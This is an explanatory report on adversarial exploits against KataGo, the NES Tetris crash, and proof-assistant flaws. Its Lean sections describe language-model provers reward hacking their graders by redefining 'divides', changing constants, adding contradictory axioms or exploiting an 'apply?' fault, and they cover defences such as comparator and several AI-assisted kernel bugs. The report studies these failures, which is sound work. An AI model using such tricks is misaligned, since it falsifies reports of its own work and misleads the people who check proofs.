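| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The defences had some effect, since the original adversary had won 97 per cent of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions from the arms race, beat the final version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

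The arms race also shows why patching one attack at a time is slow. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but finding enough different attacks to train on takes far more. Several rounds ended with a weak adversary because the team had to limit compute. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the original version won 66 per cent of games against the final one with 4,096 visits each.

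Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Another option is a training method that generalises better from the attacks used in training. To a human player, the rings in all these attacks look much the same, and anyone who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against the rest. But KataGo kept losing to new variants after training on many others.

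### The gift attack

Most of the team's new adversaries started from the finished cyclic adversary, which made them likely to rediscover rings. To encourage a different attack, Tseng and colleagues started one from an early stage of that adversary's training, before rings had become its main method. It learned what they call the gift attack and beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though KataGo is already stronger than any human at 64 visits.

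The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The adversary prepares a dead group so that KataGo needlessly plays two stones next to it. The adversary captures both stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here the rule forbids it because that would recreate an earlier position. The adversary then completes a second eye, which makes its dead group alive.

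In a game on *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first makes the mistake of offering two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless. At move 344 the same mistake brings a whole group back to life. KataGo repeats it on the left side at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under this rule, its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, and offering the stones would gain it nothing even without the rule.

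At 512 visits, the adversary had won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo. After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games at the same setting. This attack was already easier to stop than the cyclic one, because extra search tends to reveal the mistake.

Pelrine also learned the gift attack, but beat KataGo with it only at a single visit per move, where the program hardly looks ahead. In some failed attempts, Pelrine received the gift but was too far behind on points for it to matter. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could explain the attack and set up the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The team guesses that the gift also depends on how KataGo values moves elsewhere on the board. If another move looks much better, KataGo plays that instead, and if it searches the local position too closely, it finds the problem. A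 person can't easily judge that balance.

### Beating the patched KataGo by hand

Pelrine also used rings against the December 2023 network. The first win, at 512 visits, came after more than 20 failed attempts. The adversary that the team had trained against this network builds an inner group with a distinctive shape, and Pelrine was following its approach. In several failures, Pelrine completed the ring and surrounded it, but KataGo responded in time to save it.

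In the winning game, Pelrine used a new idea, arranging the position so that the last threat against the ring would look like an ordinary attack on something else. At move 277, Pelrine threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, and the same move removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, as connecting it would have doomed the whole ring. It still had one chance to save the ring by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere.

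The larger rings of the May 2024 attack were easier for a person to use. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. One win in three probably overstates the success rate, because Pelrine stopped after winning. Still, this attack took far fewer attempts than the earlier one, even though KataGo searched eight times as much.

This game is also the best evidence that Pelrine understood the weakness and was not just copying games. To improve the odds, Pelrine chose a large ring, an eye for the ring, and plenty of liberties for the stones around it. The adversary's own games had shown that the eye was unnecessary and that the surrounding stones did not need as many liberties, but Pelrine included both because they had helped in earlier attacks. Pelrine was also playing a different network from the one this adversary had trained to beat.

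Patching made the attack harder for people but not impossible. Pelrine went from winning 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005 to needing more than 20 attempts for one win against a patched program, or three attempts with a better version of the attack. The comparison is imprecise because Wang and colleagues don't report how much JBXKata005 searched.

### KataGo in 2026

The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. In 2026, AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, announced in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo had since released a major new network design based on transformers. AI Sensei found the new networks much stronger for the same amount of search, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

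That does not prove the new networks judge rings correctly. The 2024 vision transformer lost to cyclic attacks, so changing the type of network is not enough by itself. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which was more robust than a purely convolutional one but still misjudged some rings. However, the vision transformer had learned only from its own games, without the ring positions that Wu has been adding to KataGo's training since 2022. Whether a person can still beat the current KataGo with a ring is an open question.

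People can still beat KataGo when given a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat the program, but Pelrine, an amateur, had already beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. The Korean report by 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin began that game with a two-stone advantage, won by 4.5 points after 290 moves, and appears to have relied on ordinary strong play.

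## Tetris: a crash reached first by a program, then by human players

StackRabbit, a program by Greg Cannon, was built only to play Tetris well, unlike the program that beat KataGo, which was trained to make KataGo fail. In 2021, StackRabbit played so well that the game crashed. Two years later, a 13-year-old crashed the same game with an ordinary controller.

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid ten squares wide. The player turns them and moves them sideways to fill rows. A full row disappears, which players call clearing a line, and one piece can clear up to four lines. The game ends when the stack leaves no room for a new piece. In the 1989 version for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the level normally rises after every ten lines. The speed last increases at level 29, where a piece falls the full 20 rows in a third of a second. For decades, level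 29 was as far as people could get.

### StackRabbit's run

StackRabbit searches through possible placements for each piece and estimates how good each resulting board would be. Nintendo Life (2022) reported that the program still had to react to pieces as they appeared, but without human limits on reaction time or button presses. According to Gizmodo, the run lasted about an hour and five minutes and ended at level 237 with 102,252,920 points. Cannon's video of the run dates from the summer of 2021, according to Nintendo Life.

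StackRabbit was playing a modified copy of the game. In *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*, the player and blogger biggiemac42 explains that the copy's scoring code differed from the original's, which stops counting at 999,999 points. This matters because the scoring code causes the crash. On the original game, the first crash can come as early as the move to level 155.

### Why clearing a line can crash the game

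Whenever a piece lands, the game adds

(level + 1) × base

to the score, where the base is 0 for no lines, 40 for one, 100 for two, 300 for three and 1,200 for four. The NES processor has no instruction for multiplying, so the game adds the base to the score level + 1 times. A single line that takes the player to level 155 is worth 156 × 40 = 6,240 points, and the game adds 40 to the score 156 times.

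*Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, by negative-seven, describes why these additions are slow. By this stage the score has long been stuck at 999,999, so adding 40 means carrying a one all the way up the digits. The game then resets the score to 999,999 before the next addition. Clearing a single line takes longest because 40 is the only base score that doesn't end in two zeros, so each addition needs an extra carry.

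The game has a sixtieth of a second to do this work. Each time the console finishes drawing a frame, it interrupts the processor, which updates the screen and then returns to what it was doing. At ordinary levels the game has finished and is waiting when the interrupt comes, but at very high levels it is still working.

Being late can crash the game because the game and the screen code store temporary data in the same two bytes of memory. The game writes the address of the code it needs next into these bytes, then jumps to that address. If the interrupt comes between these two steps, the screen code overwrites the address and the processor jumps to the wrong place. It then runs whatever is there as code, which almost always crashes the game.

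The vulnerable step takes about 40 of the nearly 30,000 processor cycles in a frame, and the game crashes only if it reaches this step just as the frame ends. The danger therefore comes and goes as the level rises. Before level 155, the game has time to finish the step even after a single line, which takes longer to score than two, three or four. Several levels later, scoring a single line takes so long that the interrupt arrives during the additions, which don't use the two bytes, so the game continues. By then, clearing two, three or four lines can cause the crash. A piece that clears nothing still makes the game add zero level + 1 times, but this takes long enough to cause a crash only from level 247.

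### From the code to a table

One programmer had worked out much of this years before StackRabbit's run. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a 2014 article about an earlier Tetris-playing program, includes a disassembly of the game, which translates the cartridge's binary code into readable instructions. The programmer traced a crash at around 1,550 lines to the scoring loop, stopped it by limiting the loop to 30 additions, and expected the program to clear over a billion lines with this patch before losing. The patch removed the cause of the crash, whereas the patches for KataGo added examples to its training and left it open to new variants.

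Players still needed to know which line clears crash the game at which levels, so they worked out how many processor cycles the game uses in each situation and put the results in a large spreadsheet. Besides the level and the number of lines, it covers details such as whether the player pushed the piece down and whether the next-piece box is on. Many entries are probabilities because some small delays vary unpredictably.

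In *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* (January 2024), biggiemac42 turned the spreadsheet into advice for players who want to get past the crashes. The table summarises this advice.

| Level | What can crash the game | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 154 to 155 | A single line, always | Clear several lines at once |
| 156 | A single line, about 4% of the time | Accept the risk |
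| 157, including the move to 158 | A single line | Clear several lines at once |
| 166–173 | Two, three or four lines | Clear only single lines |
| 174–246 | Nothing | – |
| 247–255 | Landing a piece, even without a clear | On the worst levels, push pieces down or switch off the next-piece box |

A player can also use the same table to cause a crash instead of avoiding one, by clearing a single line to enter level 155, without needing to understand interrupts.

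Guesses made without the table could be badly wrong. In a 2022 discussion on TASVideos, a site for games played with pre-programmed inputs, one participant suggested that the easiest way to avoid the crash was to stop clearing four lines at once. That is good advice at level 170, but on the way into level 155, clearing a single line is most dangerous. Another participant replied with the correct explanation, more than a year before any person crashed the game.

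### Reaching level 155 by hand

The table is no use to someone who can't reach level 155. At level 29, pieces land before holding down a direction button can move them to the side. Hamilton (2024), in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat 'Tetris'*, describes how players got round this. In 2011 one of them reached level 30 by hypertapping, which means vibrating the fingers to press the button faster than the game moves a piece when the button is held. By 2018 players had reached level 35 this way, but they got stuck there.

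The next advance, in 2020, was rolling. The player drums the fingers of one hand on the back of the controller, and each tap pushes the button against a finger of the other hand. By 2022 one player had reached level 95 by rolling. Both techniques are older than StackRabbit's run, so neither was derived from it.

From level 138, another bug gives the pieces strange colours, some almost invisible against the black background. Players practised the darkest levels and adjusted their screens. Justin Yu, the 2023 world champion, lost one long game on level 146 because the family television had no remote control for turning up the brightness.

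Players also had to want to crash the game. In MIT News' *MIT junior Justin Yu crashes “Tetris”*, Yu says that several people had been capable of it for over a year, but most players don't like playing for 40 minutes without a break. Tournaments gave them little reason to try, because from 2022 most tournaments used a modified game that speeds up again at level 39, which made very long games rare.

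### The first human crashes

Willis Gibson, who plays as Blue Scuti, crashed the original, unmodified game on 21 December 2023. After 1,489 lines, clearing exactly one more would have taken Gibson to level 155 and been certain to crash the game, but Gibson cleared three and the game continued. PC Gamer reports that clearing a single line at level 157 has around a 70 per cent chance of crashing the game. Gibson was struggling with the dark colours at that level but cleared a single line, and the game froze. Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)* gives the score as 6,850,560, which players had to calculate separately because the display had stopped at 999,999.

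Yu, who had been racing Gibson to be first, crashed the game on 3 January 2024, and a third player, PixelAndy, did so shortly afterwards. Both cleared a single line to enter level 155, as recommended in the table, so their games are better evidence for the table than Gibson's, which took some luck. Few others could have tested it, because only six people had ever reached level 138 at the time of Gibson's run.

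### Past the last level

The game stores the level in a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. After level 255, the level returns to 0 and the pieces fall slowly again, which players call rebirth.

Michael Artiaga, a 16-year-old two-time world champion who plays as dogplayingtetris, became the first person to reach the rebirth on 6 October 2024, after 81 minutes and 3,300 lines, according to Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?*. Level 235 took 20 minutes because a bug in the level counter requires a player to clear about 800 lines to finish it. Artiaga kept playing after the rebirth and finished with 29,486,164 points, Heise's *Rebirth* reports.

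However, Time Extension's *History Has Just Been Made On NES Tetris* (2024) notes that the copy of the game used in this run was modified so it would not crash before the levels started again. The run therefore shows that a person can play fast enough for long enough to reach that point, but not that anyone can avoid the crashes.

Avoiding crashes would be much harder. On level 249 of the original game, a player has to push down every piece except the T and the J, or switch off the next-piece box as the piece lands. Each mistake has a more than 50 per cent chance of crashing the game. Clearing ten lines takes about 25 pieces, and about 18 of them will need this. A player who ignored the rule would have less than a one in 250,000 chance of getting through the level.

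Even inputs programmed in advance may not avoid the crash on a real console. A player called quad8 used them to get through all 255 levels on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. quad8 did this without disabling the crash, partly by pressing buttons at moments that changed the timing. But when another player ran the same inputs on a real NES, the game crashed at level 160.

### How much the program contributed

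According to Hamilton, progress had stalled until StackRabbit's run showed that very specific events could crash the game, which prompted players to map them all. The video certainly made the crash better known, and players still use its names for the strange colour schemes. It is hard to say whether they would have made the table without it, since the 2014 article had already described the crash and its cause.

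The run was also a poor guide to when the original game crashes. The 2014 article's figure of around 1,550 lines corresponds to level 155 in a game started at level 0, which is 82 levels before StackRabbit's crash. According to biggiemac42, the modified scoring gave players misconceptions about the crash for a long time. A modification also made a difference in *Submission #7624* (m_riss, 2022), a programmed run on a copy of the game that displays a seventh digit of the score. The judge who reviewed it found that the same button presses crash the original game halfway through the run.

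StackRabbit vividly demonstrated the crash, but people developed the explanation, the table and the finger technique. Pelrine could learn the cyclic attack from the adversary's games because they contained the whole strategy, but StackRabbit's game contained no method that Gibson could have copied.

*My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes how human players overtook an automated testing tool. The software-testing company Antithesis named a conference room after Tetris in 2021 because it believed its tool had beaten the game. Teenage players later reached parts of the game that the tool had not, and Grieser, an engineer at Antithesis, set out to catch up with them.

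## Proof assistants: models that got proofs accepted without proving anything

StackRabbit reached the Tetris crash by accident, and the crash only ended its game. But a language model learning to write proofs can benefit from a bug in the proof-checking software, because its training rewards every proof the software accepts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that two such models were being rewarded for proofs that proved nothing.

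### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written as code. Both models wrote proofs for Lean, the proof assistant that AI developers use most.

The user writes a statement, for example that the square of every even number is even. Below it, the user writes tactics, short commands such as "take any even number", "write it as *k* + *k*" or "finish with algebra". Lean's front end carries out the tactics and builds a complete proof in which every step follows from a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks whether that proof establishes the statement.

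This division lets people use complicated tactics without trusting them, since the kernel should reject any invalid proof a faulty tactic builds. A user can leave a gap in a proof by typing `sorry`. Lean then accepts the unfinished proof with a warning and records that it depends on `sorryAx`, which is an axiom (a statement Lean takes as true without proof).

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that a proof assistant's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is the one the user intended, or whether the program that collects the results reads them correctly.

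### Why training finds the gaps

A model writes many attempts at each problem, a grading program runs them through Lean, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. If a share *v* of the attempts are valid proofs and a share *c* are invalid but accepted, the average reward is *v* + *c*. An increase in *c* therefore raises the reward as much as an equal increase in *v*.

On hard problems it may well be *c*. A common training method scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If a model makes 32 attempts and only one passes, because of a fault in the grader, that invalid proof scores about 5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so training pushes the model strongly towards the invalid proof. A trick that doesn't depend on the mathematics will also work on other problems, where it earns more reward. This is called reward hacking, which means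 scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

### The "apply?" fault

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three of its claimed proofs that relied on a fault in Lean. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The other two came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model and were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

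All three used `apply?`, a tactic that suggests theorems from Lean's library that fit the current goal while a user is writing a proof. If nothing it finds completes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can carry on, and Lean should warn that the proof is unfinished. But `apply?` used a kind of placeholder that Lean normally inserts after reporting an error, so Lean suppresses further messages about it. The faulty proofs also contained a mismatch between universe levels, the ranks into which Lean sorts its objects to avoid paradoxes. When both were present, the warning did not appear, and Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the normal kernel check.

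The kernel had therefore not accepted a false proof, but a grader that treats a lack of error messages as success would still have counted the problem as solved.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) write that DeepSeek's own paper reported the exploit. Lean's developers removed the fault, so versions 4.20.0 and later don't have it, but many people who grade proofs run older versions. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0 to test the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench. Their grader accepted a proof if it compiled and did not contain the word "sorry". When they checked which axioms the accepted proofs used, they found that some depended on sorryAx. With 32 attempts per problem, they had to remove four proofs found by simple repeated sampling and 11 found by a search that used the grader's verdicts to decide what to try next. With 128 attempts, they had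 to remove eight and 19. Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the difference to the search, although a search guided by a faulty grader might be expected to find more fakes.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the editable file

The second model, from the Chinese technology company Meituan, had 560 billion parameters. Around step 80 of its training, the share of accepted proofs jumped. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports that the team became suspicious and traced the jump to its grader, which was built from existing open-source tools.

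The grader checked only that the file compiled and that the model had not changed the theorem it was supposed to prove. The model could edit everything else in the file, because real proofs often need extra definitions and intermediate results. The team sorted the resulting tricks into nine patterns and illustrated them with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition.

The problem concerns a non-empty set *S* of positive integers such that, whenever *n* is in *S*, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. *S* must contain every positive integer, but proving this properly takes some number theory. A model can avoid that work by adding a line above the theorem that redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. Since *S* contains at least one number *n*, and every positive integer now "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, *S* contains them all. If the file defines 2025 separately, under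 a name such as `year`, the model can instead change its value to 15. The expression then becomes 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ = 0, which every positive integer divides. Cruder tricks include adding a contradiction as an axiom and inserting a command that makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem.

In the "divides" example, the kernel correctly accepts a valid proof about a different notion of divisibility. The flaw is in the grader, which compares the wording of the theorem but not what the words mean.

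The team then wrote a checker that turns the original problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which show the structure of the code, and looks for forbidden differences between them. They added the checker to the grader and restarted training from step 80. The table compares 1,024 proofs from the model that kept cheating until step 100 with 1,024 from the restarted run at step 96.

| Proofs that passed | Cheating model | Repaired model |
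|---|---|---|
| Compiles in Lean | 1,003 | 715 |
| And leaves the theorem unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| And passes the new checker | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model scored far higher than the repaired model under the two earlier checks. But the new checker rejected 71 per cent of the proofs that had passed both, which left the cheating model with little more than half the repaired model's score. The cheating had evidently displaced real proving. The checker also rejected 29 per cent of the repaired model's proofs, so the repair hadn't removed all the cheating. The figures in the last row may still be too high, because any trick the checker doesn't detect would count as a valid proof.

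### From known tricks to general checks

People built the LongCat checker, like the patches for KataGo, from examples of the attack. Lean users had been working on a more general defence, which inspects what Lean has built instead of searching the code for suspicious text.

In May 2025, Rute (2025) recommended that a stricter checker export the finished proof, check it in a trusted kernel, and report which axioms each result depends on. Rute advised against relying on `#print axioms`, Lean's own command for listing axioms, because it is part of the user interface and may have bugs.

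The Lean Language Reference now takes a similar position. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For honest proofs, `#print axioms` catches most remaining problems. It normally lists at most three standard axioms for a sound proof. If it lists `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap, and any other name means the proof relies on an extra assumption.

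The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover submits a separate solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which isolates any harmful code, and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

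These general conditions rule out the LongCat tricks. The fake "divides" fails because comparator compares definitions as well as wording. The added contradiction fails the axiom check, and a file that stops before the theorem has no proof to export. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say comparator would not deal with the `apply?` fault. That is hard to reconcile with the manual, since comparator requires a proof that the kernel has accepted and, by their own account, `apply?` had not produced one.

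Many people still grade proofs by searching for forbidden words. In February 2026, Hatfield described a test of 297 open problems that banned 19 words from proofs and printed the axioms each proof used. The mathematician Johan Commelin replied that the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs was a tool called comparator.

Comparator depends on the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a kernel bug that could let a false proof through. It also depends on whoever writes the challenge file to state the intended theorem, because no check inside Lean can confirm that they did.

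### A statement that compiles but is wrong

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives an example much like this one:

`∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

The statement "for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* > 2, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ ≠ *z*ⁿ" looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and it compiles in Lean. But it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version adds that *x*, *y* and *z* are greater than zero, as in the AI-generated proof that Asher (2026) examines in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*.

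Nobody can prove the faulty version, so a person who tried would soon notice the mistake. But a model asked to prove or disprove it could disprove it by substituting zeros. The kernel would correctly accept the result, which someone could then misreport as a Lean-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Such mistakes are common in the collections used to test provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in five collections and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the computer could certify the defect, for example by finding a counterexample. The total counts some problems more than once because the variants overlap. In one collection, a problem had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could solve it without doing the intended mathematics.

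### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard set out what a reader should ask before believing that a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four questions, which in short are:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
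4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Comparator can largely settle the third, and checking the proof with several independent kernels helps with the fourth. The first needs a person to check it. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code the month before. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code attached could easily have assumed it did.

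Even an expert may find the statement too long to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This is reasonable evidence for a model that works on the real theorem, but much weaker for one like LongCat's, which had learned to change definitions until the theorem became easy.

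The second question can be hard to answer for practical reasons. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A bet on whether people would notice

After the kernel bug of July 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet 256 dollars, for charity, on whether a false AI-generated proof will fool Lean experts within a year. The proof counts only if it passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it publicly, and they take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

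Both bettors expect models to cheat. The one betting that experts will be fooled argues that companies are pushing models hard to produce accepted proofs, and that training with rewards keeps producing models that cheat. Cheating may already have led a model to a kernel bug, since it is unclear whether OpenAI was deliberately looking for all the bugs it reported to Lean's developers. This bettor also has a background in computer security, where attackers regularly break assumptions that everyone had thought safe.

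The other bettor, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, thinks a fake would be hard to hide from people who had reason to look. They can inspect a Lean proof at almost every stage, and a trick that gets past one check tends to look odd in another. For example, the attack that used the July bug had to bypass Lean's front end, which catches the error that the kernel missed (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Code that bypasses the front end usually stands out. This bettor worries more about a small trick buried in an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading statements.

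The first bettor may be more likely to win through misleading statements. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Lean has shipped with a kernel that has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. That makes a successful attack on every kernel at once much harder, but it doesn't help a reader faced with 5,600 lines of definitions.

There is also some evidence that models are not yet looking for kernel bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (December 2026), the Lean developer who supervised the work on that kernel, reported never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The `apply?` proofs seem to contradict this, unless Breitner meant only the kernel, which was the context of the remark, or only deliberate attempts. DeepSeek's model was rewarded for using a bug, but nothing suggests the model knew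 it was a bug.

The bet's outcome will not show how often models exploit Lean during training. A model could find a kernel bug and use it for months inside a company, and the first bettor would still lose if no one posted the resulting proof. The first bettor could also win without any bug in Lean, if two experts took three days to notice a badly written definition.

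## Proof assistants: AI-found errors in the proof checkers themselves

DeepSeek's and Meituan's models exploited the software around Lean's kernel, but the kernel itself worked correctly. In 2026, people using AI found a series of errors in kernels. Some were soundness bugs, which let a kernel accept a false statement. A single soundness bug can ruin a proof assistant's guarantee, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

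### From one contradiction to any theorem

Suppose a kernel has accepted a contradiction, that is, a statement *A* and its denial. Let *Q* be any other statement, true or false.

1. *A* is true, so at least one of *A* and *Q* is true.
2. *A* is false.
3. Therefore *Q* is true.

This reasoning works for any statement *Q*, including Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation. Lean has a rule for it called `False.elim`. `False` is a statement with no valid proof, and the rule turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any other statement.

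The rule that anything follows from False has legitimate uses. Lean's manual gives the example of a function with separate answers for numbers below 11, numbers above 13, odd numbers and 12. The programmer must also handle any other number. None exists, so `False.elim` closes the case. The contradiction there depends on the impossible assumption that such a number exists. A soundness bug can produce a proof of False that depends on no assumptions, which an attacker can use to prove any statement.

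### An error found with GPT-5.6 Sol

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The attack uses a metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean reads the file. A metaprogram can send a declaration, such as a definition or a theorem, straight to the kernel. The kernel rejected stray variables (symbols like *x* that nothing had introduced) in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs.

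The bug posed little practical danger. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for that version, the malicious metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, was safe from this bug.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing had never found an exception.

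Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean listed no axioms for it. The official kernel accepted it, as did a recent version of nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator alone gave no protection either, as the Lean Language Reference acknowledges, because the fault survives when Lean exports the proof for checking elsewhere.

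Kumar does not seem to have expected the result to stand. In a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, the post that announced the bet on fake proofs, one of the bettors explains that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch a company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The bettor adds that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

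To show how Kumar's proof cheated, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False on 28 July and reported it to Lean's developers. They pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) then described an independent reproduction, a self-contained package that proves 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0 without any axioms. Lean's own tool for rechecking finished proofs also accepted this proof.

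### The argument that nobody checked

Suppose an airport inspects suitcases by having an assistant copy the contents into a transparent tray. The assistant works from a packing list that omits one pocket. The inspector examines everything in the tray, finds nothing wrong, and approves the suitcase. The airport then loads the original suitcase onto the plane, including the pocket that was never inspected.

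Lean's kernel had the same kind of bug in its handling of inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build an object of that type. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, meaning the new type appears inside another type. A family tree, for instance, could consist of a person and a list of family trees, which puts "family tree" inside "list".

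The kernel simplifies a nested definition before checking it, replacing the nested part with a generated auxiliary type, such as "list of family trees". The auxiliary type contains only what the constructors of the outer type use, so it omits any argument for a phantom parameter, which is a parameter that no constructor mentions. The kernel checked the simplified definition and then accepted the original without ever examining the omitted argument.

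In Gopinathan's reduced example, the nested part is `L (E w) b`, where `E` is the type being defined, `L` is the outer type, and `b` is the phantom argument. An attacker could replace `b` with nonsense, and the example uses a malformed projection. A projection reads one field of a structured object, such as the postcode of an address. This one tries to read a field of type `C` from `w`, which has the unrelated type `W`. The kernel then confuses objects of different types, and the example uses this confusion to derive False.

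The front end does check such arguments, so the attacker bypassed it by using a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent this. De Moura, Lean's creator, rejects the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself.

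### Why nanoda accepted it too

Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different fault. When checking a projection, it did not verify that the type named in the projection was the type of the object.

These faults had separate origins, but one proof could exploit both. The official kernel never checked `b`, so Kumar's proof could use that spot for the kind of nonsense that nanoda, the second checker, would accept.

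Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. The version that accepted the Collatz proof was a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. If the model had read Chen's report, half of the attack adapted a known fault.

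A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code. A checker in another programming language or by another author therefore gives little protection against errors in the parts it copies.

### What the reduction made possible

Kumar's proof ended in a statement about the Collatz conjecture, so a reader might look for a mistake in the number theory. Gopinathan's version is a proof of False that contains a few artificial types and an argument that disappears. A reader can see at once that the conclusion is wrong and has far less material to search for the cause. The bug was fixed quickly, which is good evidence that the reduction helped.

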